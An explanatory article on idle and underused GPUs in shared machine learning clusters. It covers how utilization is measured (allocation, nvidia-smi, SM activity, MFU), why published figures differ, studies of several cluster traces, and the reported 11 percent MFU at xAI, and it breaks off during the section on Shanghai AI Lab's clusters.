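# Idle and underused GPUs in shared machine learning clusters

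## What is a shared GPU cluster, and in what ways can a GPU in it be idle?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but today GPUs and similar accelerators train and run most AI models. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) gives a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Because GPUs are so expensive, companies and universities rarely buy them for a single project. Instead, they put hundreds or thousands into a shared cluster, which many teams use through a common queue.

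Much of this hardware does little at any given moment, sometimes while people wait days for it. The university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored had both long queues and low use. The word "idle" covers several ways a GPU can be doing nothing, which have different causes.

### What the GPUs are for

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes a GPU as a set of computing units (streaming multiprocessors, or SMs) attached to fast memory. The A100, which is common in the clusters researchers have studied, has 108 SMs. The newer H100 has 132 and the B200 has 148, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs*. The basic step in a neural network is a multiplication followed by an addition. Counting these as two operations, an A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

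A GPU can get near that peak only with a very large amount of work that can run in parallel. A GPU program splits each function into blocks, and each block runs on one SM. A function with only one block uses one SM and leaves the other 107 empty.

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked on Philly, Microsoft's in-house training service. In each round, the GPUs use a batch of examples to compute how each number should change, and the program applies the changes. This repeats for thousands to millions of rounds. When a job uses several GPUs, each typically holds a full copy of the model, works on its own portion of the data, and exchanges results with the others before the next round,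 so one slow GPU delays the rest.

Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. Online inference answers a user who is waiting, and offline inference works through a batch with nobody waiting. GPUs are inefficient at processing requests one at a time. NVIDIA illustrates this with a network layer that has 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. A GPU processing 512 examples together does 315 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory, but only one per byte when it processes a single example. A V100, an older GPU, can do between 40 and 139 operations in the time it takes to move a byte, depending on where on the card the data sits. With a single example, its arithmetic units therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for memory.

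### Nodes, network and scheduler

GPUs sit in servers, which operators call nodes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters, of about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, in which each node has two ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight A100s. Eight is the usual maximum, but smaller nodes are common; the university cluster has two or four GPUs per node. A job also needs some CPU capacity and main memory to feed its GPUs with data. *What are the recommended resource requests and limits for GPU Pods*, a help page from the cloud provider CoreWeave, suggests about 15 virtual CPUs and 225 GB of memory per GPU on a node with eight H100s.

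Inside a Meta node, a fast switch links the eight GPUs. Two networks connect the nodes, one for the data that GPUs exchange during training and another for storage and control. GPUs that are farther apart communicate more slowly. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's shared cluster, where one switch joins 32 to 64 nodes, or roughly 256 to 512 GPUs. A job there communicates at full bandwidth only if it fits under a single switch.

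A job is one piece of work that a user submits, and the scheduler is the software that queues jobs and picks GPUs for them. Meta uses Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Alibaba uses a customized version of Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. A job holds its GPUs until it ends or something stops it. Each team normally has a quota, a limit on how many GPUs its jobs can hold.

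### One job from start to finish

Suppose a team at Microsoft in late 2017 wanted 16 GPUs from Philly. A team member submitted the training code and the number of GPUs, and the system added CPU cores and memory in proportion. The job then joined its group's queue. If the group had used up its quota, the job waited unless the scheduler could lend it GPUs that other groups weren't using.

Besides room in the quota, the training software needed all 16 GPUs at the same moment (schedulers call this gang scheduling), and it ran faster if they were close together, ideally in two nodes of eight. So the scheduler collected GPUs as they came free, for two to three minutes. If it could not complete the set, it released them all, waited two minutes and tried again. After a fixed number of failures, it accepted a more scattered set. While the scheduler waited to complete a set, the GPUs it was already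 holding computed nothing, a small form of idleness that no user's code could have prevented.

Once the job started, no other job could use its 16 GPUs. Jeon and colleagues record three ways a job could end: it completed successfully, its user killed it, or the system stopped retrying it after repeated failures.

A cluster can also preempt a job, which means stopping it before it finishes to give its GPUs to another job. Philly started preempting jobs only when 90 percent of all GPUs were in use. At Meta, a job becomes eligible for preemption after two hours and can run for at most seven days. Alibaba does not preempt high-priority jobs, and it charges less for low-priority jobs because it may preempt them.

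CPUs switch between programs all the time, but jobs on Philly had whole GPUs to themselves, partly because of the slow-GPU problem. Another program on the same chip would slow one worker unpredictably, and the other 15 would wait for it. The hardware also had poor support for fine-grained sharing. It has since improved, but Li and colleagues still find that programs on one GPU interfere with each other more than programs on one CPU, and that the ways of dividing a chip are coarse and inflexible. Memory is another obstacle. Large generative models can fill a GPU's memory on their own, and Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a program that runs out of memory can disrupt others on the same chip.

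Default settings also favor assigning whole GPUs. Kubernetes' *GPU allocation*, the documentation for NVIDIA's driver in that system, describes exclusive access to one whole GPU as the mode that needs no configuration. With extra setup, an administrator can instead have programs take turns on a GPU, run them side by side, or split some GPU models into hardware slices with their own memory bandwidth. Alibaba supports sharing, but its users rarely choose it.

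### Four conditions of a GPU

A GPU can be inactive yet unavailable to other jobs because the job that holds it has exclusive access. We can classify most idle GPUs by whether a job holds the GPU and whether a program is loaded on it.

| Condition | Does a job hold it? | Is a program loaded? | What the GPU is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | No | No | Nothing, at its lowest power |
| Deep idle inside a job | Yes | No | Nothing, at its lowest power |
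| Execution-idle | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing, well above its lowest power |
| Active but lightly used | Yes | Yes | Computing on a small part of the chip |

The next job in the queue can't always use an unassigned GPU. If the scheduler places a two-GPU job on an empty eight-GPU node, six GPUs remain free, but a job that needs a full node can't use them.

Deep idle inside a job often occurs at the start. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job that begins by downloading a large model, so the GPU has nothing loaded until the download ends. Sheinberg and colleagues also saw many very short jobs that never used their GPU, and they suspect that some users had requested one by accident. Lei and colleagues use "deep idle" for unassigned GPUs too, which makes sense for measuring electricity use because the chip is in the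 same state either way. But people waiting in the queue care whether a GPU is assigned, and only the scheduler's records show that.

Lei and colleagues coined the term "execution-idle" for a GPU that has a program loaded but shows less than 5 percent activity on every available measure of computing and memory, and less than 1 GB per second of communication. In their cluster data, they count only periods of at least five seconds. During one job, an L40S GPU drew around 110 watts in such periods, compared with about 35 watts after the program ended. The GPU's clock keeps running fast, probably so that work can resume without delay. In a controlled test, power draw was still high after 2,048 seconds (about 34 minutes). A typical case is a chatbot between two requests, when its model stays in the GPU's memory because reloading it for each user would take too long.

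For the last condition, Sheinberg and colleagues ran an endless loop on an A100 and varied how many of its 108 computing units (SMs) the loop occupied. The most common measure of utilization registers only whether anything is running, so it can read 100 percent when a program occupies one SM and more than 99 percent of the SMs are empty.

Not all of this idleness is waste. A free GPU is a loss if someone who could use it is waiting; otherwise it is ordinary spare capacity. A few minutes of deep idle are normal while a model downloads, but a whole night of it is probably a mistake. Execution-idle is the hardest to judge from outside, because an interactive session that a developer has needlessly left open can produce the same readings as a service that has to stay ready for its next user.

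Some of the reserve is deliberate. Users told Li and colleagues that they request more GPUs than they currently need so that they can handle daily traffic peaks and special events, and have a fallback when something fails. Operators call this margin headroom. At Alibaba, a team can lend out its headroom by marking a task "Standby" for some hours. Low-priority jobs then use the task's GPUs until the team wants them back, and the team gets a rebate.

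Who loses money on an idle GPU also depends on who holds it. Alibaba's cluster bills internal departments for the capacity their jobs request, so if a department holds a GPU but doesn't use it, the operator is still paid and the department bears the loss. Light use is a different kind of loss because, without sharing, the scheduler cannot give the unused part of a GPU to anyone else, however long the queue.

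### What a cluster trace contains

Most of what outsiders know about these conditions comes from cluster traces, which are records of the jobs on a cluster over weeks or months. Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace*, for example, covers two clusters from March to August 2023. One row describes a job by user "u5907", a scrambled identifier, on one node with eight GPUs and 128 CPUs. The job waited 13 seconds, ran for 2,693 seconds and completed. Its "GPU time" of 21,544 seconds is the running time multiplied by eight, so it would be the same even if the program had never used the GPUs.

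Separate files contain activity readings for each server, taken every 15 seconds. The public job table doesn't list the servers each job ran on, so a reader cannot match those readings to particular jobs. Researchers inside an organization can use more detailed data. Jeon and colleagues combined the scheduler's log with the jobs' output and per-minute hardware readings, so they could follow what each job did with its GPUs.

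Traces also leave out some jobs. Alibaba's excludes the initial training of its largest models, which usually takes place on dedicated clusters, and Lei and colleagues let users opt out of theirs. The lack of information about users' intentions is a more serious gap for anyone trying to tell wasted GPUs from those held in reserve. The Shanghai table lists the type of workload and how the job ended, but not why a user wanted eight GPUs or whether anybody looked at the job while it ran.

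### Idle, unwatched and abandoned

"Idle" describes the GPU itself. A GPU is unwatched if no person or alert would detect what is running on it, and abandoned if whoever requested it has left or no longer needs it. A GPU can be all three at once, but none of these conditions implies another. The distinction matters because people easily assume that nobody would notice what happens on an idle GPU.

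Whether a GPU is idle is a separate question from whether anyone is monitoring it. A serving GPU waiting overnight for morning traffic is idle, but it may well have alarms and an on-call engineer. A training job that runs at full load all weekend while its owner is away is busy, but nobody is watching it unless an alert covers it. Monitoring can also miss idleness. According to Kokolis and colleagues, Meta's clusters run health checks on every node every five minutes, but the checks are for faults such as GPU errors and missing file systems, so a healthy idle GPU would presumably pass them all.

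Traces are also poor evidence on this point because they cannot show whether an administrator read the recorded measurements at the time, or would have acted on them. In Lei and colleagues' data, a program logged the power and activity of every idle GPU each second, which shows only that the GPU was idle and was being measured.

Identifying an abandoned GPU requires evidence about its owner. Google faced this problem with cloud projects, the containers in which its customers keep servers, data and accounts. Melnyk and Inamov (2021) write in *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* that organizations occasionally forget whole projects, which then cost money and create security risks. Their tool looks at signs of use such as network traffic and logins. As The Cyber Post quotes them, it recommends cleaning up projects with little activity and reclaiming projects with high activity "but no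 active project owners". A GPU in a project of the second kind could be running at full capacity, and a search for idle hardware would miss it.

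## How is GPU use measured, and why do published figures differ so widely?

Published figures for GPU use range from about 5 percent to 96 percent. The low figure is an often repeated estimate for companies' cloud GPUs. The high one is what the investor Anjney Midha calls the proper standard in *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a Latent Space podcast episode from June 2026. Much of the spread arises because people use "utilization" to mean at least half a dozen different quantities, though clusters also differ. The same cluster can score 90 percent on one of these quantities and close to 10 percent on another in the same hour.

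### What the scheduler records

The allocation ratio is the share of a cluster's GPUs that the scheduler has assigned to jobs. An operator can calculate it from the scheduler's log, without installing anything on the GPUs. The University of Chicago's *Utilization*, a public dashboard for the university's cluster, reports a ratio of 77.7 percent for the year to date. A note on the page explains that the scheduler, Slurm, records whether a job was given a GPU but not whether the GPU was busy. The university has not yet deployed the software that would measure each GPU.

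The page also gives a figure of 73.5 percent for the same jobs over the same period, with a different denominator. The 77.7 percent figure leaves out the hours when hardware was down or in maintenance, while the 73.5 percent figure covers every installed GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour). GPUs were available for 94.6 percent of the installed hours, and 94.6 percent of 77.7 is 73.5. The 77.7 percent figure is closer to a ceiling on the time chips spent computing, which could be anywhere below it, but someone who saw only "78 percent utilized" would probably take it for the computing time itself.

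Midha's 96 percent is also an allocation figure. At Google, where Midha's co-founder built scheduling software, 95 percent allocation supposedly counted as an outage. Midha adds that most single-tenant clusters fall short of this. Midha's current company, AMP, pools computing capacity for AI labs, so it benefits if people believe that separate clusters waste a lot.

### What nvidia-smi shows

Most users see a different number, device-reported utilization, because NVIDIA's driver comes with a command-line tool, nvidia-smi, that displays it. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the manual for the library behind the tool, defines the number as the percentage of time in the last sample period "during which one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

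The definition does not account for how much of the chip the kernel occupies, so nvidia-smi can show 100 percent for a loop running on just one of an A100's 108 computing units (SMs). DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring tool for data centers, measures SM activity separately, and when Sheinberg and colleagues ran their loop, this reading tracked the number of SMs in use. On the cluster's real jobs, too, nvidia-smi gave systematically higher figures than DCGM's SM activity reading. According to a reply in *GPU utilization*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, even a single thread on one SM is enough for 100 percent. An A100 has room for 2,048 threads on each SM, or about 221,000 in all.

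DCGM also offers the coarse number, so installing it does not by itself solve the problem. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide for users of its monitoring system, lists a field called "GPU Util" and describes it as the same figure that nvidia-smi reports. When a paper gives only DCGM as the source of its utilization data, readers still don't know which measure it used.

The coarse number is good enough for some purposes, such as finding idle GPUs. If it stays at zero for an hour, the GPU has almost certainly done nothing. High readings are hard to interpret. Small kernels can produce one without much useful output, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) lists several other causes: a program may be waiting on memory, synchronizing with other GPUs, or stalled.

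### Activity inside the chip

SM activity takes into account how many SMs a program uses. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for these DCGM readings, defines it as the fraction of time in which at least one warp (a group of 32 threads that run together) was active on an SM, averaged over all SMs. A kernel that occupies every SM for the whole interval has an SM activity of 100 percent. The figure is 20 percent if the kernel occupies a fifth of the SMs for the whole interval, or all of them for a fifth of the time.

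An average GPU utilization of 20 percent can mean that a program uses a fifth of the chip continuously, or that it fills the whole chip in bursts that add up to a fifth of the time. An operator who wants to share the GPU would like to know which is happening, because a second job could run alongside the program in the first case but would have to take turns with it in the other.

SM activity can still overstate how well a program uses the GPU, because a warp that is waiting for data from memory counts as active. NVIDIA describes a value of 80 percent or more as "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective use, and says a value below 50 percent likely indicates ineffective use.

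The names of these measures also cause confusion. NVIDIA defines SM occupancy as the number of warps resident on an SM, as a fraction of the most it can hold. Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, tells its users that SM occupancy is the fraction of the GPU's computing units that are actively working, which is closer to NVIDIA's definition of SM activity. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) uses "SM utilization" for a reading from another NVIDIA tool, Nsight Compute, which compares the throughput of the SMs with their peak. The paper notes that this is not a count of SMs with an active warp. Two papers that both report an "SM utilization" of 40 percent may therefore have measured different things.

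Collecting the finer readings also takes more work. DCGM needs administrator privileges for them, some GPUs cannot record all of them at once, and an operator has to pause collection when a developer wants to use certain other NVIDIA tools. Sheinberg and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Weakley and colleagues, who found that few scientific computing clusters had adopted DCGM. Weakley and colleagues attributed this to poor compatibility with older GPUs and the effort of connecting DCGM to existing monitoring systems.

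### Memory and power

"Memory use" can mean how full the memory is or how busy it is. In NVIDIA's library, memory utilization is the percentage of time in which a program was reading or writing the GPU's memory. DCGM has a finer measure, the fraction of cycles in which data moved, which in practice reaches about 80 percent at most. Between requests, a chatbot's GPU may have nearly full memory but be close to zero on both measures. Full memory is therefore not evidence that a GPU is working, though it does show operators that a second program won't fit.

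Nearly every data center GPU reports its power draw, but this is an imperfect substitute for a measure of use. Execution-idle GPUs also draw well above their lowest power, so a raised reading does not show that the chip is working. Lei and colleagues calculate that the 756 GPUs in their university cluster used 74,491 kilowatt-hours in 31 days, or 41.6 percent of what the GPUs would have used at their rated power throughout. This percentage does not measure the cluster's utilization, because the total includes electricity that idle GPUs consumed, and because a program that mostly waits for memory can run all day without bringing the chip to its rated power.

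### Useful arithmetic

Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, compares the arithmetic that a model requires with the most that the chips could do. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication.)

MFU = operations the model requires per second ÷ (number of GPUs × peak operations per second of one GPU)

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters would need about 60 billion operations per token. If each A100 processes 2,000 tokens a second, it does 120 trillion useful operations per second. Its peak is 312 trillion, so the MFU is 38 percent.

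Even a program that only multiplies will fall short of 100 percent. In NVIDIA's documentation, a test program written to load the A100's tensor cores, the circuits for matrix multiplication, reached about 253 trillion operations a second, or 81 percent of the peak. DCGM showed the tensor cores as 93 percent active during such a test. A likely reason for the gap is that the advertised peak assumes full clock speed, and a heavily loaded chip often slows down.

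MFU is hard to use in a shared cluster because someone has to know how much computation each model requires and how fast it is training. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate MFU from tensor core activity and clock speed, which the hardware already reports, so users don't have to change their programs. However, these measurements don't show which operations were useful. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, and the estimate would include this repeated work.

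A low MFU is unavoidable for some work. When a V100 processes a single example in NVIDIA's network layer, waiting for memory limits its MFU to 2.5 percent, even if the memory transfers data at full speed.

### From readings to an average

Analysts have to combine thousands of separate readings into one number per job. Gao, He and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs* (2024), a study of jobs inside Microsoft, set out the usual method. Suppose a job holds N GPUs from time t(0) to time t(K), and the monitoring system takes a reading u(i, j) of GPU i at each time t(j). The average for one GPU is

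U(i) = [u(i, 1) × (t(1) − t(0)) + … + u(i, K) × (t(K) − t(K−1))] ÷ (t(K) − t(0))

and the average for the job is

U = [U(1) + … + U(N)] ÷ N

Each reading is weighted by the time since the previous one. If a GPU's readings are 90 percent for 50 minutes and zero for 10, its average is 75 percent. If the job also holds a second GPU that it never uses, the job's average is 37.5 percent.

The formula divides by the time the job held its GPUs, so it leaves out GPUs that no job held. A cluster could be half empty and still have a high average. The result also depends on whether an analyst averages over jobs or over GPU-hours. In Sheinberg and colleagues' data, about 18 percent of jobs never used their GPU, but most of them were very short, and together they took up only 2.8 percent of reserved GPU time.

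Infrequent readings also lose information. The number in nvidia-smi covers one second at most, so a system that collects it once a minute observes less than 2 percent of the job's running time. Over a long job the errors mostly cancel out, but short pauses are missed. Sheinberg and colleagues took readings every tenth of a second and found a 16-GPU job in which the GPUs were idle for one second in every seven, probably while they waited for each other. Readings averaged over ten seconds would hide those gaps.

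### One cluster, several figures

Accurate figures for the same cluster can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 100 GPUs has 2,400 GPU-hours available per day. Jobs hold 90 percent of those hours. A program is running on the GPUs for 60 percent of the time that jobs hold them, and SM activity averages 40 percent while it runs.

| What the operator counts | GPU-hours | Share of 2,400 |
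|---|---|---|
| Hours held by jobs | 2,160 | 90% |
| Hours held, with a program running | 1,296 | 54% |
| The same hours, multiplied by SM activity | 518 | about 22% |

The operator could truthfully report that the cluster is 90, 54 or 22 percent utilized. An analyst who looks only at jobs, as Gao and colleagues did, would report 60 percent. If the running programs do useful arithmetic at 20 percent of the chips' peak, the MFU averaged over the day and all 100 GPUs is about 11 percent, although only 10 percent of the GPU-hours were free for anyone else.

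### How long a pause counts as idle

People who agree on the measure can still disagree about how long a GPU must be inactive to count as idle. Lei and colleagues' five-second limit suits a study of electricity, because a ten-second stall wastes power whether or not anyone could have used the GPU then.

*The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a small shared system at RMIT University in Melbourne. To find machines that other researchers could use, it counts a machine as idle after 30 minutes below 5 percent GPU utilization, with one reading a minute. The paper describes these readings as the percentage of computing units that are active, but the NVIDIA library it names as the source normally reports the percentage of time that the GPU is active.

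*Making GPU Clusters More Efficient with NVIDIA Data Center Monitoring Tools* describes a stricter rule for NVIDIA's own research clusters, where a job counts as idle only after a full hour of continuous inactivity, measured by the coarse utilization number. NVIDIA engineers were building a service to end idle jobs, and a short limit would have ended healthy jobs while they were downloading software, loading data or saving a copy of a model.

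For example, a job might hold one GPU for 24 hours. It spends 20 hours training, including stalls of ten seconds in every minute that add up to 3 hours and 20 minutes. Halfway through, it pauses for another 40 minutes to prepare data. After the training ends, the user forgets to close the session, and the GPU sits idle for the last 3 hours and 20 minutes.

| Shortest pause that counts | Idle time | Share of the day |
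|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7 h 20 min | 31% |
| 30 minutes | 4 h | 17% |
| 1 hour | 3 h 20 min | 14% |

The engineers' starting figure for idle waste at NVIDIA, roughly 5.5 percent, was based on the one-hour limit. With a five-second limit, it would very likely have been higher, perhaps by a lot.

### The frontier lab at 11 percent

In spring 2026 a claim began to circulate that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used only about a tenth of its GPUs. The claim goes back to an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who became xAI's president after SpaceX acquired the company. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes Nicolls calling xAI's training performance "embarrassingly low" but gives no percentage. The number comes from The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, in which a person who had seen the data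 in an internal memo put the company's MFU at around 11 percent "in recent weeks". The memo is unpublished, so the public evidence for the figure is one anonymous account.

The claim changed as others repeated it. In the written introduction to the podcast with Midha, Latent Space's hosts wrote that xAI "could be running at sub-10% MFU", without giving a source. Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks whether 90 percent of AI chips are "wasted", attributes that sentence to Midha, replaces "MFU" with "GPU utilization", and adds that the labs leave 90 percent of their computing power idle. The English-language press also treated low MFU as idle hardware, as in Mujtaba's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*.

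With an MFU of 11 percent, every one of xAI's GPUs could still have been running a program around the clock, with nvidia-smi showing 100 percent, if the programs spent most of their time waiting for memory or for other GPUs. The figure therefore does not mean that 89 percent of the chips were switched off or waiting for a job. Like the operator of the invented cluster, xAI could not have lent out the missing 89 percent.

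xAI's 11 percent is still a poor result. Latent Space lists 21 percent for the training of GPT-3, about 30 percent for two other early large models, and 46 percent for Google's PaLM. Midha puts today's best at 60 to 70 percent. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggle to pass 40 percent, but called 11 percent appallingly low. If the 11 percent figure applied to all of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that The Information attributes to xAI, about 137,500 running at 40 percent could have done the same training.

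The 11 percent figure does not show whether some of xAI's chips also stood idle. The Information attributes low utilization partly to researchers pausing between bursts of training to study the results. Those pauses would lower the MFU only if xAI averaged it over all its GPUs and all hours, and the article does not say whether it did. Better evidence of spare chips came later, when xAI handed over Colossus 1, a cluster of more than 220,000 GPUs, to its rival Anthropic. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the cluster may have had more capacity than users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, needed.

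## How busy are GPUs while training and research jobs hold them?

Since 2019, researchers have published data from about ten shared clusters at companies, universities and government laboratories. In most of the clusters where researchers measured how often the GPUs held by jobs were running a program, the figure was about half the time or less. The exception was two clusters in Shanghai for developing large language models, where the typical GPU was running a program almost constantly.

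Measurements from before 2025 are outdated because they describe older chips and, in many cases, much smaller models than clusters run today. But the older studies explain in more detail than newer ones why GPUs wait, and some of the causes, such as GPUs waiting for each other, also appear in the newer data.

### Philly, 2017

Jeon and colleagues followed 96,260 jobs on Philly, Microsoft's training service, for 75 days in late 2017. Fourteen groups shared its thousands of GPUs. A monitoring program recorded each GPU's device-reported utilization once a minute. Jobs held most of the GPUs, but those GPUs averaged about 52 percent utilization.

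| GPUs in the job | Completed jobs | Jobs killed by their user | Failed jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 37.0% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 51.1% | 34.4% | 51.0% | 45.2% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 60.6% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| 16 | 44.9% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 40.4% |
| All sizes | 52.4% | 43.0% | 60.4% | 52.3% |

Failed jobs kept their GPUs busier than completed jobs did. Failed and killed jobs took up about 55 percent of all GPU time, so high utilization does not mean that the work produced a usable model. Even completed jobs often ran longer than they needed to. Jeon and colleagues could track training progress in about 2,500 jobs, and the completed ones spent an average of 62 percent of their GPU time on the last 0.1 percent of improvement.

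The 52 percent is also an upper bound, because Philly's GPUs could not report how many of their computing units (SMs) were busy. If programs used half of the SMs on average while they ran, average SM use over the whole period was 26 percent.

The 16-GPU jobs had the lowest average GPU utilization, about 40 percent. No server in Philly had more than eight GPUs, so these jobs had to run on at least two servers and exchange results over the network after each round of training. To measure how this affects utilization, Jeon and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, on two GPUs in four different arrangements.

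| Arrangement | Device-reported utilization | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPUs in one server | 57.7% | 114.8 |
| One GPU in each of two servers | 49.6% | 98.0 |
| The same, with another job running inside each server | 37.5% | 75.6 |
| The same, with two other jobs that also use the network | 36.5% | 74.1 |

Splitting the job between two servers slowed it by 15 percent. Neighboring jobs slowed it further because they competed for the connection inside the server that carries images to the GPUs. In the last arrangement, they also competed for the network. The same number of GPUs processed 35 percent fewer images in the worst arrangement than in the best. Utilization and speed fell roughly together, so even this coarse measure of utilization reflected useful work fairly well here, probably because the program was the same each time.

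Real jobs on Philly followed the same pattern. 16-GPU jobs averaged 43.7 percent utilization on two servers, 40.9 percent on four and 28.6 percent on eight. (Elsewhere the paper gives 34.3 percent for two servers and does not explain the difference.) These jobs trained different models, so the trace alone cannot prove that spreading them out lowered utilization, but the experiment makes it likely. Jeon and colleagues recommend that schedulers make jobs wait longer for GPUs close together, because training runs are long enough to make up for the delay.

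### Three clusters from around 2020

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a paper about Shanghai AI Lab's clusters, gives a median GPU utilization of 4 percent for Alibaba's PAI cluster in 2020, compared with 48 percent for Philly. PAI had 6,742 GPUs, and the data cover 1.26 million jobs over two months. The 4 percent includes serving jobs as well as training, and serving jobs may hold a GPU while they wait for requests. Users could also request part of a GPU, and the average job requested 0.7 of one.

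The Chinese AI company SenseTime released an even larger trace. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes 3.36 million jobs that ran between April and September 2020 on Helios, a group of four clusters with 6,416 GPUs. About half of the jobs used no GPU. The trace cannot show how busy the GPUs were, although other researchers often cite it as evidence of low GPU utilization. Hu and colleagues worked from scheduler logs, and their "cluster utilization" is an allocation ratio, the share of GPUs that those logs record as active. Sheinberg and colleagues list Helios among the studies that read utilization from the GPUs every 100 seconds, but Hu and colleagues mention no such readings in describing the trace. The Shanghai paper leaves Helios out of its comparison of GPU utilization because the data are not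 available.

Li, Arora and colleagues used readings from the GPUs themselves to study MIT's SuperCloud, which has 448 V100s and serves AI researchers, including some working for the US Air Force. Their 2022 paper, *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System*, covers 47,120 GPU jobs over 125 days. The median job had an average utilization of 16 percent, and only a fifth of jobs averaged more than 50 percent. Li and colleagues call this measure "SM utilization", but the readings come from nvidia-smi, so the share of SMs in use was probably even lower.

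The researchers also recorded 2,149 jobs in more detail. The median job in this group was using its GPUs for 84 percent of its running time, which seems inconsistent with an average utilization of 16 percent. The figures probably differ because many programs use the GPU in short bursts. If a program runs on the GPU for a fifth of every second, the GPU appears active every second, but its average utilization is 20 percent.

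Utilization depended heavily on what a job was for. The median was 21 percent for completed jobs and 15 percent for jobs that users stopped early, typically because other settings looked more promising. It was zero for interactive sessions, in which a developer writes and tests code. Interactive sessions were 3.5 percent of jobs but took 18 percent of the GPU-hours, because they usually ran until they reached a limit of 12 or 24 hours.

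About 70 percent of GPU jobs on SuperCloud started within a minute, because the operators had bought enough hardware to meet demand and let several jobs share a server. The low utilization may have wasted money and electricity, but it rarely kept other users waiting.

### Platform-X, 2021: causes in the code

Jeon and colleagues looked for causes in the way Philly placed its jobs. Gao and colleagues examined the code of jobs on Platform-X, another internal Microsoft service. From the jobs that developers submitted over ten days in August 2021, they randomly picked 400 that had run to completion with an average utilization of 50 percent or less. Their study shows why utilization was low in these jobs, but it doesn't show how common such jobs were, because it included only jobs with low utilization.

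Two researchers independently examined each job's scripts, logs and measurements, and asked the job's owner when a case was unclear. They found 706 problems, nearly two per job.

| Cause | Share of the 706 problems | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow copying of data from main memory to the GPU | 27.9% | Change settings in the loading code |
| Batches of unsuitable size, mostly too small | 25.6% | Process more examples at a time |
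| GPUs waiting while the job saves the model | 16.4% | Save in the background |
| GPUs exchanging data with each other | 7.1% | Exchange less often, or compress the data |
| CPUs preparing data during the job | 4.0% | Prepare it beforehand, or on the GPU |
| Too little GPU memory for more work | 3.1% | Add GPUs, or use memory-saving software |
| Nine other causes | 15.9% | Various |

These are shares of problems, not of lost GPU time, so a cause behind a quarter of the problems could account for much more or much less than a quarter of the idle hours.

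Gao and colleagues judge that small changes to code or scripts would fix 85 percent of the problems. The most common problem often comes from a default setting in PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks. PyTorch loads data into ordinary main memory unless the developer tells it to use memory that the system has locked in place, from which the GPU can copy data faster. Batch size is harder to get right, because developers often can't tell what a shared GPU can handle until the job runs on it. In one example, the fix was to raise the batch size from 32 examples to 384. This works only if the GPU has memory to spare, and a very large batch can make training less stable unless the developer adjusts other settings.

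A few lines of code for saving the model can leave a GPU idle for more than half of a job. Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which they can resume after a failure. One job with a single V100 saved a checkpoint after every pass through its data. Each pass took an average of 168 seconds, including 96 seconds to save the checkpoint. The program moved the model to main memory, sent it over the network to shared storage, and only then began the next pass. The GPU could therefore compute for at most 72 of every 168 seconds, or 43 percent of the time, and its measured utilization averaged 39.6 percent.

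The remedy is to save the checkpoint on the server's own disk and copy it to shared storage in the background while the GPU continues training. In the paper's sample code, this takes fewer than ten new lines. If saving to the local disk takes six seconds, each pass takes 78 seconds, the GPU can compute for 92 percent of the time, and the job finishes in less than half its previous time.

If this job's background copy takes about 90 seconds, it will still be running when the next checkpoint is ready, and the copies will pile up. To prevent this, the owner could also save after every second pass instead of every pass, at the risk of losing a little more work in a crash.

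### Language models in Shanghai, 2023

GPU utilization was much higher at Shanghai AI Lab, which used two clusters, Seren and Kalos, to develop large language models. Together they had 4,704 A100s. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, which covers March to August 2023, puts median device-reported utilization at 97 percent on Seren and 99 percent on Kalos. Most readings were close to either 0 or 100 percent. Median memory use was 75 percent on Kalos, compared with 10 percent on PAI.

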